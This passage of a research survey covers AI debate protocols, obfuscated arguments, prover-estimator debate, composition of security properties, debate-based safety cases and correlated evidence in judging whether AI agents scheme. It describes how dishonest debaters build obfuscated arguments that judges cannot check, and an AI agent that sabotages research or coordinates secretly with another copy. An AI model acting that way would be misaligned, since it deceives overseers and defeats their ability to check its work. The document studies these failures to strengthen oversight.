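The advantage depends on the rules. Suppose the defender has to support its claim with one statement about each of the ten modules, and the critic has to choose one statement to dispute. All ten are true, so the critic loses whichever it chooses, and the manager approves the leak as before. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in trials with human debaters. Dishonest debaters made statements that were each correct but misleading together, and their opponents could challenge only one at a time. The researchers added an item that a debater could always dispute, the claim that the statements together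 supported the answer. This item resembles the "system integration" line on an estimator's list, except that a critic that knows of a mismatch has a strong reason to use it.

### What the critic and the judge have to manage

The critic first has to find the danger. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same neural network for both debaters, so that the critic isn't too weak to refute the defender's lies. But the two debaters may then have the same blind spots. If the network overlooks the addresses in the log when it defends the software, it may well overlook them when it criticizes the software. If the critic finds no danger, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than if an independent expert found none.

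The critic also needs a short way to show the danger. Irving and colleagues point out that this is difficult in simulations that involve chance, where every step can look normal while the overall pattern is wrong. Suppose it rains heavily on one day in ten, and the defender presents a simulated season of 100 days with heavy rain on 60. Heavy rain is plausible on any one of those days, but a season like this would practically never happen. The critic could not pick out a wrong day, but it could point to the total. Irving and colleagues doubt that a critic can always find such a revealing measure. A danger that builds up from thousands of small effects in a large system could be just as hard to show.

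Finally, the judge has to recognise the danger. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so a manager who is sure that a staff-only log is harmless may dismiss a correct warning. Long debates are also hard to follow. In theory, the judge only needs to understand any three consecutive statements out of a hundred, but Irving and colleagues expect that people judging this way might make more mistakes. To show such a judge the leak, the critic would have to mention the log's contents and the status page close together.

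The evidence itself can also cause harm. If the critic proved the leak by quoting real log entries, it would reveal customers' addresses to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues more generally that debaters can be honest, keep to the task and still disclose information they shouldn't.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

In Barnes and Christiano's trials, people debated physics problems that were too hard for the judges to solve. Changes to the rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, but not with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a mistake. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but neither debater can find the mistake.

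In a simple case, a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be vastly harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements must be false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

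Barnes and Christiano describe a method that works for other subjects. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but the opponent doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then supports each assertion with two more, built in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

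The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks each is 99.9% likely to be sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are sound is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to think each step 99.995% likely to be sound, which is more confidence than people can usually justify. A dishonest critic can therefore say that a correct argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, and an honest critic would have to say the same about an obfuscated argument. Any step the judge checks will be sound in the honest argument and almost certainly sound in the obfuscated one, so a few checks won't tell them apart.

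The same difficulty can arise with interaction risks. Suppose a critic has good reason to think that software with 30 modules is unsafe, because most similar systems have leaked data, but can't find which of the roughly one billion groups of modules is responsible. A judge who requires a specific fault will pass the software, while a judge who accepts general suspicion will reject all software of this size, including software that is safe.

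Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can rely on only two kinds of argument. One is small enough that checking it piece by piece would find any mistake. The other is so robust that it fails only if it contains many mistakes. Later protocols build on both.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues follows the first approach and requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For AI-written software, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

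*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and gives the critic an easier job. One system, the prover, defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the false one. At the start, the prover answers the main question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is correct. Each round then goes as follows.

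1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using the estimator's own probabilities. It works out whether the current claim would be true in that case and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if it named the direction of the error correctly and loses if it named the wrong one.
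5. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

To see how this works against obfuscation, suppose the prover falsely claims that a large number is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Suppose also that the estimator knows exactly one of these subclaims is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also saying that one of the ten is certainly false. Every combination of true and false subclaims that the protocol might draw then makes the main claim false, which agrees with the estimator's earlier probability, so the prover gains nothing.

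The prover then picks a subclaim and splits it into ten again. After three splits it has reached one of 1,000 small ranges, and the estimator gives a 99.9% probability that this range contains no factor. If the prover calls this figure too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. Under the 2018 rules, the critic would have had to find the range containing the factor, and guessing would have succeeded once in 1,000 debates.

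An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number, ρ. Suppose each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors occur in whatever pattern does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every value of ε, the overall answer is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly fail, so ρ is 1 / 0.25, or 4. An argument that needs all 45 of its subclaims to be true is much more fragile, because one false subclaim is enough to ruin it. If that subclaim is chosen at random, each has a 1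 in 45 chance of being the false one, so ρ is 45.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about the prover's payoff, measured on a scale where it can win or lose at most 1 in the last round. If the prover answers honestly, and can give a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, then its average payoff over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator for which

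prover's average payoff ≤ (share of its answers that are correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The estimator can make the margin η arbitrarily small by using more computation. A prover that answers half the questions wrongly therefore earns only about half as much as an honest one. This second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest prover. But an honest prover with only unstable arguments also loses. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

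The reward for honesty shrinks quickly as arguments become less stable. With three rounds, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but about 1 in 4 million if ρ is 45. The margin η has to be smaller than this for honesty to be the better strategy. The computation in the proof grows with 1/η², so raising ρ from 4 to 45 would multiply it by about 260 million. The computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each round, because the estimator has to consider every combination of them.

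The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. The original theorem about PSPACE has a similar limitation, since training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of AI oversight should focus on what the systems can learn.

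### How stable a claim of safety is

The estimator can't win by pointing to a fault it has found, which was the critic's main advantage in the shop example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) again lets the critic choose where to look. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, and if the objection is correct, the defender loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim for the next round.

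The critic can pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. Li and colleagues showed that if the defender's claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. Over d rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64 for each debate, and running 300 debates raises it to 99%. The guarantee applies to each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

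The definition of ρ makes it possible to compare different arguments about the shop's software. The table assumes that each argument takes one round.

| Argument | ρ | Chance that one random check catches a false claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find a drug effective, since two thirds do | 4 | 25% |
| The software leaks, because the log contains addresses and the status page quotes the log | 2 | 50% |
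| No two modules are dangerous together, because each of the 45 pairs is harmless | 45 | 2.2% |
| No group of modules is dangerous, because each of the 1,013 groups is harmless | 1,013 | 0.1% |
| The software leaks nothing, because ten descriptions of what the modules read and write show no path for private data | 10 | 10% |
| The software leaks nothing, because a filter removes personal data and everything published passes through it | 2 | 50% |

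An interaction risk doesn't in itself violate the stability condition, because showing that two modules leak data together takes only a couple of facts. Showing that no such risk exists is harder, at least when the defender goes through the combinations one by one. For an argument that needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and random checks are no better than going through the whole list. If the protocol limits ρ to 10, a defender that argues this way will lose even when the software is safe. Rejecting safe software is less dangerous than approving a leak, but a company that can't get safe software approved may stop using the protocol.

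Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can only ask people for judgements needs roughly ρ^d of them when the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step and a different question at the end of every branch. A better argument can reduce this number. The arguments in the last two rows of the table are about leaks in general, but they need far fewer facts than a list of 1,013 groups. A developer could therefore make software easier to oversee by building in a safeguard that covers many combinations at once, such as the filter. However, the claim that everything passes through the filter may depend on all ten modules, so some of the difficulty can return in the next round. The filter also doesn't help with the memory problem.

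Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check for claims that need every detail to be right, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This could suit some interactions in software, where one can often state exactly what must never happen.

Li and colleagues' guarantee also depends on a valid split, in which correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the main claim. They assume that people can easily check whether a split is valid. "The software is safe because each of its ten modules is safe" is not a valid split, and a judge who accepts it will approve software with the leak no matter how carefully the debaters examine the modules. The theorems therefore help with finding a false subclaim, but the people who decide which splits to accept must still judge whether the subclaims together establish the main claim.

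### A safety case that relies on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use debate to argue that a particular AI system is safe. The system does AI research inside an AI company, and the main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. One copy, the agent, runs experiments for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Another copy, the oracle, advises the staff but can't run code.

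The argument makes four main claims. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. A system that plays well gives correct answers most of the time. The system will keep doing so in use because debate training continues. The mistakes that remain are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Interactions threaten the second claim in two ways. First, the claim depends on stability, and Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank because they aren't yet sure how to support it. Second, a debater could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. In the shop, for example, "the log is private" might mean that only staff can read it, while "the status page shows nothing private" might mean that it shows no passwords. Both statements would be true, but together they wouldn't show that the system is safe, and a judge who saw only one would have no reason to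 object. Some debate protocols penalise this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The fourth claim depends on counting bad actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, of which at most 1% are bad. The agent would then take at most ten bad actions per run, far too few for sabotage. But this count leaves out actions that are acceptable one at a time and harmful together. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that further methods may be needed for errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful". Their design gives some protection, because the finished paper must pass several debates about it as a whole, and the resets make it harder for the agent to spread a plan over many runs.

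The paper includes a separate claim that using the agent and the oracle together adds no risk. The argument for this claim would have to rule out secret coordination between the two, for example, but the paper doesn't develop it.

Buhl and colleagues say that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques and applies only where a few mistakes can't do great harm. Later work by Li and colleagues makes the missing evidence about stability easier to define, because ρ can be calculated once someone has written down how the subclaims combine. Writing that down may be the hardest part for a research paper, which draws on experiments, earlier results and the researchers' judgement.

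## When verdicts on parts can be combined into a verdict on the whole

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), when such an argument goes through a list, it proves its conclusion only if the list is complete and the claim "distributes" over the items, meaning that it holds for the whole whenever it holds for each item. "The software contains no code copied from a competitor" distributes over the shop's ten modules, because any copied code would have to be in one of them. "The software leaks nothing" doesn't distribute, because modules that leak nothing on their own can still leak when combined. If engineers can't yet show that both conditions hold, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to include the gap in the argument as a claim without evidence, so that nobody forgets it.

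Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model may rely on an incomplete list of risks. The company's framework sets thresholds for three kinds: people misusing a model, a model speeding up AI research, and a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that also has goals of its own. The six reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover that. They also describe a danger in which a current model weakens the company's safeguards, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. A reviewer who tested each model separately could easily miss this.

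### Two secure systems that leak once connected

Since the 1980s, computer security researchers have studied which properties of systems still hold when the systems are connected. Suppose a computer serves both secret and public users. It has noninterference, a property defined by Goguen and Meseguer, if secret inputs don't change public outputs. A tester could check one case by running the system with and without the secret inputs, keeping the public inputs the same, and comparing what the public users see.

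This comparison works only if the inputs fully determine the outputs. Many systems also depend on chance or timing, so two runs can differ for harmless reasons. For these systems, researchers use a related condition called deducibility security, which holds when nothing public users see lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that two systems can each meet a condition of this kind while the system formed by connecting them fails it. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example. System A receives secret messages from users and sends secret messages of its own. At some point it publicly announces "stop" and then reports whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent was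 odd or even. The public learns nothing about the users from this, because an odd total could mean that a user sent one message, or that A sent one and the users none.

System B works like A, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it. Now connect the two so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends its "stop" to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and no user sends any, both report "odd". If a user also sends A one secret message, A has counted four and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". When the reports differ, the public can deduce that a secret user sent something. A's own messages hid this when A ran alone, but now B counts them too.

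*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) notes that different teams usually build the components of a large system, so they would like to verify the security of each one separately and know that the finished system is secure. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that this doesn't work for the secrecy condition that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. Two programs that each meet the condition can break it when they run in parallel.

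The problem arises when messages travel in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that combining systems preserves noninterference as long as there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends out can come back to affect it. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) compared a wider range of secrecy conditions. Four still hold when one system only feeds another, but two of those can fail when there is feedback.

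Designers who need two-way connections can require each part to meet a stricter condition, which McCullough proposed and called restrictiveness. Under this condition, a secret input may not change anything that affects the system's later public behaviour. B fails this test, because one extra secret message just before "stop" changes its report. Brackin and colleagues prove that if every component is restrictive, the connected system is restrictive too. However, the test also rejects B where it would never be connected to a system like A.

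*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar negative result for AI agents. Suppose one agent can read customer data but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the data. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they can. Spera shows that checking agents one at a time can't guarantee safety when a forbidden ability requires two others at once. The proof needs only three abilities, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 sampled records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities together. The sample came from public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

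Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the methods, also describes a quick way to check a particular combination. The overseer lists everything the agents can do between them, then keeps adding abilities whose requirements are all on the list until there are none left to add. The combination is unsafe if the final list includes a forbidden ability. For the shop's software, somebody would first need to have thought of the rule that private data becomes public when it is in the log and a public page quotes the log. The check would then find the leak in one step.

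### Writing down what each part assumes

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a reviewer checks each part under stated assumptions about the others. The verdict is that the part will behave in a certain way if the rest of the system behaves as assumed. Somebody then has to discharge the assumptions by showing that the other parts do behave as assumed.

For the shop's software, the verdicts might be as follows.

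| Module | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Only staff will see customers' names and addresses | Every module that reads the log shows its contents only to staff |
| Publishing | Nothing private will appear on the status page | The error log contains nothing private |

Both conditional verdicts are correct, but neither assumption holds. A manager who tried to verify the assumptions would discover the leak without reading any code. The leak wasn't apparent from the original reports because each verdict was given as "safe" when it should have been "safe if the assumption holds".

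Assumptions can hold even when two parts rely on each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a and b start at 12 and 8, they become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. Suppose the process that changes a does so by copying b and then subtracting the copy. It would subtract the wrong number if b changed in between, so it relies on the assumption that b stays the same while a is larger. The other process satisfies this assumption because it changes b only when b is larger. It relies on the matching assumption about a, and a reviewer can check each process separately.

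This kind of circular reasoning is not always valid. Abadi and Lamport imagine two processes that each repeatedly copy the other's number, with both numbers starting at 0. Each process keeps its number at 0 as long as the other does. It follows that both numbers stay at 0, because one would have to change first and neither can. Each process will also eventually reach 1 if the other does, but it doesn't follow that both reach 1, and in fact both stay at 0 for ever. The difference is that "always 0" can only be violated at a definite moment, while there is no particular moment at which "eventually 1" is violated. Abadi and Plotkin add in *A Logical View of Composition* that the guarantees must concern different processes.

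An overseer can therefore combine prohibitions more easily than requirements to act. If each module keeps addresses off the status page as long as the others do, and the page starts with none, no address will ever appear there. But if two monitoring systems are each required to raise an alarm once the other has, both can meet the requirement without either ever raising one.

McLean explains that secrecy conditions such as deducibility security don't fit this method because they concern everything a system could have done. No single run of A and B breaks a rule, because whether "odd" gives anything away depends on what else could have led to "odd". The shop's developers can avoid this problem by checking a narrower rule, that no address ever reaches the status page, but this would miss indirect leaks like the one from A and B.

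The method can handle larger systems than whole-system analysis can. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents write assumptions and guarantees for each function in a program, and a conventional checking tool tests the code against them. When the tool reports a failure that couldn't occur in the real program, the agents revise what they wrote. This approach found bugs in real device drivers that the same kind of tool could not reach by analysing all the code at once. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that bind AI agents, developers can reuse the argument about a module in a new system, but they still have to check whether that particular combination of modules is compatible.

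### Backups that fail together

Suppose a power station has two cooling pumps, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One pump is enough to cool the station. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a power cut or the same maintenance mistake. Engineers call these common-cause failures. With these failures included, both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

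A third pump of the same kind would hardly help if the shared cause disables it too. All three would fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent, but still about once in 10,000 times with the shared cause. Giving one pump its own power supply could do more good than adding several identical pumps. Testing pumps individually can't show whether their failures are independent, because each pump fails once in 1,000 times either way.

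The same arithmetic applies to AI reviewers. Two reviewers that each miss one dangerous change in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their misses were independent. But copies of one model may share far more than a tenth of their misses, in which case both would miss far more than one change in 10,000.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises analysis by parts more broadly, arguing that safety is a property of a system and not of its components, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, which made the landing sensors send a brief signal. The software would then have registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors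 could send such a signal, but the software's written requirements didn't mention it.

Leveson says that analysis by parts assumes, among other things, that a part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, that there are no feedback loops, and that analysts can examine interactions in pairs. Her method starts with the accidents to avoid and the commands that control the system. For example, an analyst would note that the command "shut down the engines" is dangerous before landing, then look for anything that could trigger the command early.

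Engineers who estimate risks from component failures reply that their models need not treat components as independent. They can add shared power supplies, maintenance mistakes and operator errors as separate entries, as in the pump calculation. They also point out that a station's owners need probabilities to decide between a third pump and a second power supply, and Leveson's method doesn't provide them. This is a good answer for dangers that somebody has already listed, but a weaker one for the lander, because no failure rate for the sensors or the software would include an accident in which both did what their specifications required. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted both kinds of analysis. They recommend that developers share their risk estimates and a model of the setting in which the AI will work, and they mention Leveson's map of who controls what as one possible form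 for that model.

### Ten correct papers and a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues apply the idea of shared causes to evidence. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research whether the next is safe. The research is used to produce an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys the agent. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the overall estimate could still be badly wrong.

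One reason is that individual papers may contain errors. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The assessment can also fail when every paper is correct, because of correlated uncertainty. This means that doubts about several findings share a cause, so the findings tend to be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value as evidence.

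They don't put numbers on this example, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose that before reading the papers, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is safe. Each paper reports a result that is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the assessor multiplies the odds by 3 for each one:

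4 × 3¹⁰ = 4 × 59,049 = 236,196 to 1.

The chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 4 in a million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case all ten papers would favour safety whatever the agent was like. Suppose also that a safe agent would always produce such results. A scheming agent would produce all ten with probability

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1.

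The chance that the agent is scheming is then (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1), or about 2.4%. This is almost 6,000 times the first answer. (If 10% is the assessor's doubt about the theory after reading the papers, the risk is 0.1 × 20%, or 2.0%.)

Authors can't prevent this by allowing for the doubt in their own papers. Each could correctly report that, given a 10% chance that the theory is false, the result favours safety by only 2.5 to 1. An assessor who multiplied ten such figures would get a risk of about 26 in a million, which is still roughly 900 times too low. Each figure would be correct, but multiplying them treats one shared doubt as ten independent ones.

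| Papers favouring safety | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if all rely on a theory with a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 20 | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 2.4% |

After about five papers, more research that relies on the same theory barely reduces the risk. One extra paper of the same strength that didn't rely on the theory would cut the risk from 2.4% to 0.8%. Research that reduced the chance of the theory being false from 10% to 1% would instead cut the risk to about 0.25%.

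Bowkis and colleagues name two sources of correlation besides shared theories and methods. Human reviewers share biases, and AI agents may share weights, training data and the reward model that scored their work. They therefore expect agents' research to be more correlated than people's, and there may be much more of it to combine. The correlations can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new generation of models learns to do so, all those papers fail together, even if their results had never been wrong together before.

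### Dependence that no pair reveals

An assessor who looks for correlations by comparing the papers two at a time would find two that use the same technique, but could miss dependence across a larger group. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

Two coin tosses show how. Toss a penny and a dime, and write down whether they match.

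| Penny | Dime | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No |
| Tails | Heads | No |
| Tails | Tails | Yes |

The four rows are equally likely. If the penny lands heads, the chance of a match is still one half, because the dime is equally likely to land either way. Knowing how the dime landed doesn't change the chance of a match either, and the coins don't affect each other, so every pair of columns is independent. But any two columns determine the third.

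Such a pattern could matter for a set of safety monitors. Suppose monitors P, Q and R each miss half of all attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If the monitors are mutually independent, one attack in eight succeeds. If R instead misses an attack exactly when P and Q give the same verdict on it, then R misses every attack that P and Q both miss, so one attack in four succeeds. If R misses an attack exactly when P and Q disagree, no attack succeeds. Every pair of monitors is independent in all three cases, so testing the monitors in pairs could not distinguish the cases.

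*Formal approaches to information hiding* recounts how Wittbold and Johnson used the same trick to show that a system can pass a standard secrecy test and still leak. In their example, a program in effect tosses a coin, shows the result to a secret user, takes a secret input of heads or tails from that user, and publishes whether the two match. The public can't rule out either input, so the program passes. But the secret user has seen the coin, so they can choose their input to get whichever published answer they want, and can send out any message one bit at a time.

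### Why oversight protocols don't yet do this

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated, probabilistic answers. The original form of debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so the conclusion is true if every step is. The subtasks of a safety assessment instead produce probabilities, such as the chance that an agent answers honestly given the results of one experiment, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they depend on one another.

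Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since its estimator can express that ten papers are either all sound or all unsound. But the protocol also needs a way to determine whether the main claim is true for any given combination of true and false findings, and ten true findings about an agent's behaviour don't establish whether the agent is scheming.

Correlation doesn't always make a safety assessment too optimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The piece has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If their doubts share a cause, the components tend to hold or fail together, so the same confidence in each gives a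 chance above 95% that all seven hold. Correlation has the opposite effect with the ten papers, because they all support one conclusion and the assessor relies on them not to be wrong together.

When every component must hold, adding up the doubts about each one gives a cautious limit on the chance that at least one fails, even if the correlations are unknown. With seven doubts of 0.7%, that chance is at most 4.9%. Barrett and colleagues also tried this method and got almost the same requirement. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and they expect a complete safety case to be even harder because it has many more than seven components.

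### Proposed remedies and tests

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety cases and forecasting, which also require combining related judgements. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which findings depend on which causes, with a probability for each link. For the ten papers, the diagram would show the shared theory as a separate item with an arrow to every paper, and the calculation would give 2.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks mainly for trying out a range of probabilities, since they don't trust any single set of numbers. An assessor who tried 1%, 10% and 30% for the chance that the theory is false would see that this probability matters more than the number of papers. But the network only accounts for the shared causes that somebody has included in it.

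Another remedy is to rely on fewer pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, rather than pick the most important papers, which would make the assessment depend on the agent's judgement. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with better predictions giving a higher score. This would make the evidence easier to review, but it might not remove a shared mistake. If all the original papers relied on a false theory, the separate agent could predict their conclusions perfectly from new studies that relied on it too.

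They also call for new oversight protocols that handle correlation, and for research on whether skills that agents learn on easily checked tasks carry over to tasks like this one. To test these ideas, researchers need problems that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but participants can't, and research projects that finished after an AI model's training data ends. Agents could also forecast sets of related events, which would show directly whether they can combine correlated judgements. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents.

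## Experiments in which people or models judge work in pieces

Since about 2020, researchers have tested decomposed oversight on small problems, mostly with known answers. We can learn about interaction risks from such an experiment only if some mistakes are in how the parts fit together and a judge who misses them gets a lower score. Few of the experiments meet both conditions.

### A relay and a tree of arguments

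The trials with programming puzzles that Wentworth found discouraging were a relay, described in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). Programmers worked on mathematical problems in ten-minute turns, each continuing from where the last had stopped. Some steps could be done separately. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. If two people's work didn't fit together, the finished program might give a wrong answer. But a relay tests whether people can do work in pieces, not whether they can judge it that way, and a team can also fail because the problem is hard.

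Ought (2020) ran another trial, this one on judging. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each with supporting quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step, which was either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with all its subclaims. Those who judged the main claim had to assume that the subclaims were true. None of the judges saw the review itself. Several people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

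The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With cut-offs chosen to reject false claims, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose those cut-offs after seeing the results, and other cut-offs did much worse. A simpler rule passed a step if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. With that rule, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, getting 21 of the 49 wrong.

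Some of these mistakes did lie between parts. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Other remarks in the review suggested they were adults (one was a college graduate), but these were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. The judge therefore saw seemingly strong evidence without the context that undermined it.

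In another case, the judges compared the subclaims with the main claim and still missed a gap between them. The subclaims were that a reviewer had stressed a film's political statements, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statement had spread, but the reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations and no single quotation showed it. Ought suggested letting this expert write explanations in future trials.

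Ought had no group of ordinary judges who read the entire review, so the trial can't show how much accuracy the splitting cost.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on a much larger task, summarising whole books, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into chunks. A version of GPT-3 summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had used to write it. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of other summaries. Having people read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

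For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the finished summaries from 1 to 7. Because they had read the whole book, they could mark a summary down if its parts didn't fit together. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than scores for any of the separate steps.

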